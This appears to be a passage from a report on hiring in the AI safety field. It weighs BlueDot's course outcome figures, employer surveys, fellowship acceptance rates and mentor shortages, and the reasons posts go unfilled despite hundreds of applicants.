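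BlueDot also does not say whether it leaves out people who already had such a role when they applied. This could make a large difference, because it advertises the technical course partly to researchers who may already work at an AI company. The surplus argument depends on how many of the other 75% applied for roles and failed, and how many never wanted to change jobs, but the figure covers only those who found roles.

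BlueDot also counts jobs at the leading AI companies as successes. It puts these companies first among the places where its technical graduates go, ahead of fellowships, policy work and new organisations. Readers may agree that these jobs are successes if they think safety staff can change how a company trains and tests its models, but not if they think a skilled recruit mainly helps the company build more powerful systems. BlueDot does not break down its outcome figures by employer, so readers who would exclude these jobs cannot work out how many successes would remain.

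## What employers and applicants reported in 2025 and 2026

BlueDot's figures don't make clear how likely a student is to get a job, but employers have described what they look for in applicants. They think well of the courses, though many want experience that no introductory course can provide.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from September 2025, covers 38 people who run organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. BlueDot courses came first on the list of ways they suggested newcomers could prepare, ahead of the Talos Fellowship in European policy and MATS. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach an applicant who was talented, or who had one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired for any role except technical research.

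This is better evidence for the courses than BlueDot's own figures because it comes from people who hire. But 80,000 Hours did not publish how many respondents named each programme or how many BlueDot graduates these leaders had hired. A course with thousands of graduates also comes to mind more easily than a fellowship with a few dozen.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers had trouble finding people who cared about the risks and could lead work with little guidance. Applicants didn't need years in AI safety if they had a strong record in another field, had thought seriously about AI and could explain why the work mattered to them. BlueDot ended by recommending its AGI Strategy course to such people. The advice fits what the managers said, but BlueDot stood to gain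 from concluding that capable people mainly lack what it teaches. It described composite candidates and did not report how many managers wanted each quality.

### From scarce supervisors to trusted references

In late 2025 John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He focused on technical safety, so his findings on governance come from fewer interviews, and he summarised impressions instead of counting answers. Even so, his account is the clearest explanation of why employers are so selective.

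An organisation that has money for more junior staff but no senior researcher with time to supervise them looks for people who can work almost alone from the start. Employers find that ability hard to judge from a CV or an interview, and a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time. They rely most on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the applicant. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

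Fellowships help because a mentor watches each fellow work for about three months and can then tell an employer what the fellow is like to work with. Someone who has only taken an introductory course lacks this reference, because their facilitator has probably never seen them do research. Completing the course may show motivation, but they will usually need a fellowship to demonstrate their ability. Since fellowships also depend on mentors, the shortage of experienced people can make it harder for the same newcomer to get a fellowship and then a job.

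Fellowships are limited by more than the number of mentors. MATS accepted 27% of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in summer 2022. Some of those it turned down may have been unsuitable, and mentoring a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. But MATS might have taken more fellows with more money or staff.

MATS (2026) also examined its own admissions and found that references from AI safety organisations were better than any other kind of reference at predicting which applicants its mentors would choose. These references predicted the mentors' later ratings of fellows only modestly, and added little to what the rest of the application showed. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The whole application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive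 cohorts. Those percentages probably understate how useful applications are, because MATS could rate only the people it admitted, who were all fairly strong. Even so, a good applicant can easily be turned down by chance, and an employer who relies on references may miss people who would have done just as well.

### AI tools and junior posts

Teichman's interviewees thought AI was making junior staff less useful. Some teams now have AI agents write entire software features. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to do technical work and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems.

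Most employers still wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly. But most of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, a change from what employers told MATS in 2024. This is a forecast. When a reader asked how the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is already recruiting in line with the forecast. In November 2026 it opened a paid residency to professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers, and did not require a background in machine learning. It argued that AI research increasingly depends on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other fields can often do this already. Each resident gets a mentor and is paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000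 a year.

If other employers also give routine work to AI, they may worsen the shortage of mentors. People usually learn judgement by doing routine work under someone who already has it. An organisation that gives this work to AI needs less supervision now, but it trains fewer of the juniors who would have become supervisors later.

### How many people are competing

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about as many as Erwan thought were working in the whole field. Many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek's own, then unpublished, research, yet many also took fewer people than they had room for.

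MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, was a little less selective than that. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Of these, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Low acceptance rates make the competition look worse than it is, because many people reapply or apply to several fellowships. About 26% of MATS applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. If everybody applied to ten programmes that each accepted 3%, and nobody received two offers, 30% could get a place. In practice, the share is lower because the strongest applicants receive several offers.

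MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but Żurek thought that other fellowships, especially short or remote ones, might do less well. For 80% of the 2026 fellows to find work in the field, it would need 1,600 to 2,000 posts for them. A field of 2,500 people that kept growing at its 2022 to 2025 rate would add only about 1,000 posts in a year, and some of those would go to people who had never been fellows. The comparison is rough because some fellows return to university, some replace people who leave, and some take a second fellowship, as 11% of the alumni did in one review of more than 600 profiles. Unless hiring speeds up a great deal, many of the 2026 fellows will not find a post in the field soon. People who have only taken an introductory course will be competing with them.

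Nobody seems to have compared the number of open posts across the field with the number of people looking for one. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) comes closest, listing the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, about four posts, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title such as director or chief of staff. Seniority was unclear from most of the remaining titles. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years. Eight organisations are a small sample, and employers fill many posts without advertising them.

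Most of the other evidence comes from organisations that train people or help them find jobs, such as MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. They know employers well, but they all benefit if people in the field believe it needs more people of the kind they supply. Żurek warned that the review relied heavily on MATS.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

In 2026 interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety and to seven people who led organisations or helped them recruit. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as technology, law, government and communications. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, but posts also stayed empty for months.

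Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an article about how hard it was for people like them to get into the field, so they were probably having more trouble than usual. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. But other evidence points to shortages and rejections at the same time, and people in the field explain this in several ways.

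In technical research, the best-supported explanation for posts going unfilled despite hundreds of applications is that employers want experience and most applicants have little. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in August 2026 that it could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with *Business Insider*. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. New laws could add to the demand. Some lawmakers want outside auditors to check AI companies, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people have the right skills for this work and that training them could take longer than many expect.

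Teaching fewer beginners would leave fewer people disappointed, but it would not produce any supervisors. Recruiting older students might, but experience alone is often not enough, because employers also want people who know and care about AI safety. Żurek heard that applicants for senior operations jobs tend to meet only one of these requirements. Seven of the 18 professionals felt they could no longer keep putting so much into moving into AI safety.

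Employers disagree about how long an experienced outsider needs to catch up. In an earlier round of interviews, one thought a research manager had to know research already, while another thought a good manager could learn enough in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety but was useful within weeks. If this is typical, a short course is almost exactly what experienced outsiders need. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends inviting people with outstanding records, then giving them about a week's reading and a weekend workshop. Few established professionals will leave a job for a three-month fellowship that may not lead to a job. One sceptical reader replied that such obstacles help to show who is committed.

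Fellowships train too many researchers and too few generalists for the jobs that employers advertise. The organisers of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists that began in June 2026, counted about seven fellowships for work other than research, with around 300 fellows a year between them. By that count, nearly nine in ten fellows are training for research. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), Żurek analysed three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board and found that 43% listed research among the main skills. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% listed management and 9% listed research. At the large AI companies, information security came up more often than research.

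These figures show what employers advertise for, which may not be what they find hardest to get. The residency's organisers said that research posts tended to attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attracted between zero and five, despite hundreds of applications. They based this on their own experience and on what other organisations had told them, and they were recruiting for a programme meant to solve this shortage.

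Generalists may struggle to find paid work in AI safety even when they hear that the field is desperate for them. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, described spending six months trying to enter the field. Marais had nearly finished two unpaid projects for AI safety organisations, taken BlueDot's short course and attended a conference, but had no confirmed paid work. One person replied that a field truly short of generalists would not expect months of free work from them, and that people should at least say it needed "highly skilled generalists". A lack of experience therefore also seems to keep applicants out of many generalist jobs.

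If the field has trained too many researchers, BlueDot could teach other skills, or at least stop students from assuming that research is the normal career. It could introduce project management, information security or the workings of government, and show students what people in those jobs do. But 30 hours is too short to train someone for a job like chief of staff, so the course would do more good by reaching people who already have these skills than by teaching the skills to beginners.

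**Employers are too cautious.** One of the 18 professionals went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers openly said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Another employer said that each round of applications usually included at least 20 people who looked ready to go further. An organisation with that many promising applicants may be causing its own shortage. In a February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, one commenter argued that if the work were as urgent as people say, employers would hire faster and train strong candidates who didn't fit perfectly.

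Relying on personal contacts narrows the search further. A hiring manager who replied to Marais said that asking trusted people for recommendations worked well but "means I don't hire from outside my circle". Recruiters' lists evidently miss good candidates too. In searches that 80,000 Hours runs for employers, roughly half of the people hired were never in its database of candidates.

Employers have reason to be cautious when a bad hire would take up a scarce supervisor's time, and the people who complain about their caution have often just been rejected. Still, employers could test more applicants without spending much longer on each. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let employers assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does but would produce less research. If slow and narrow hiring is the main problem, BlueDot has little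 reason to change its courses. Its introductions to hiring managers would help more, especially for people employers would not otherwise meet.

**Many applications are weak.** Recruiters said that some applicants used AI to match their CVs to the advertisement so closely that the CVs could not be genuine, and that some could not discuss the experience they had listed. Others had real and impressive careers but did poorly on sample tasks. At one organisation, a candidate with a less obvious background did better than these applicants. Not all 670 applicants were therefore serious competitors, but the number of applications makes it harder for a busy employer to notice the good ones.

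A course could help here by having students produce something an employer can look at. The hiring manager who replied to Marais wanted applicants to show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they were applying for. Someone applying for a recruiting job, for example, might help a small organisation fill a post. The manager did not think the evidence had to be public writing, which applicants are often told to do.

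These explanations can all be true of different jobs. The lack of senior people probably matters most in technical research, where someone has to judge the work. Cautious hiring probably matters more in operations, communications and management, because experienced people are applying for those jobs and some employers admit turning away good applicants.

Rejected applicants often get the same advice, whatever the reason for the rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 programmes. Almost half of the letters recommended BlueDot. This helps people who applied too early, but many recipients have already taken the courses.
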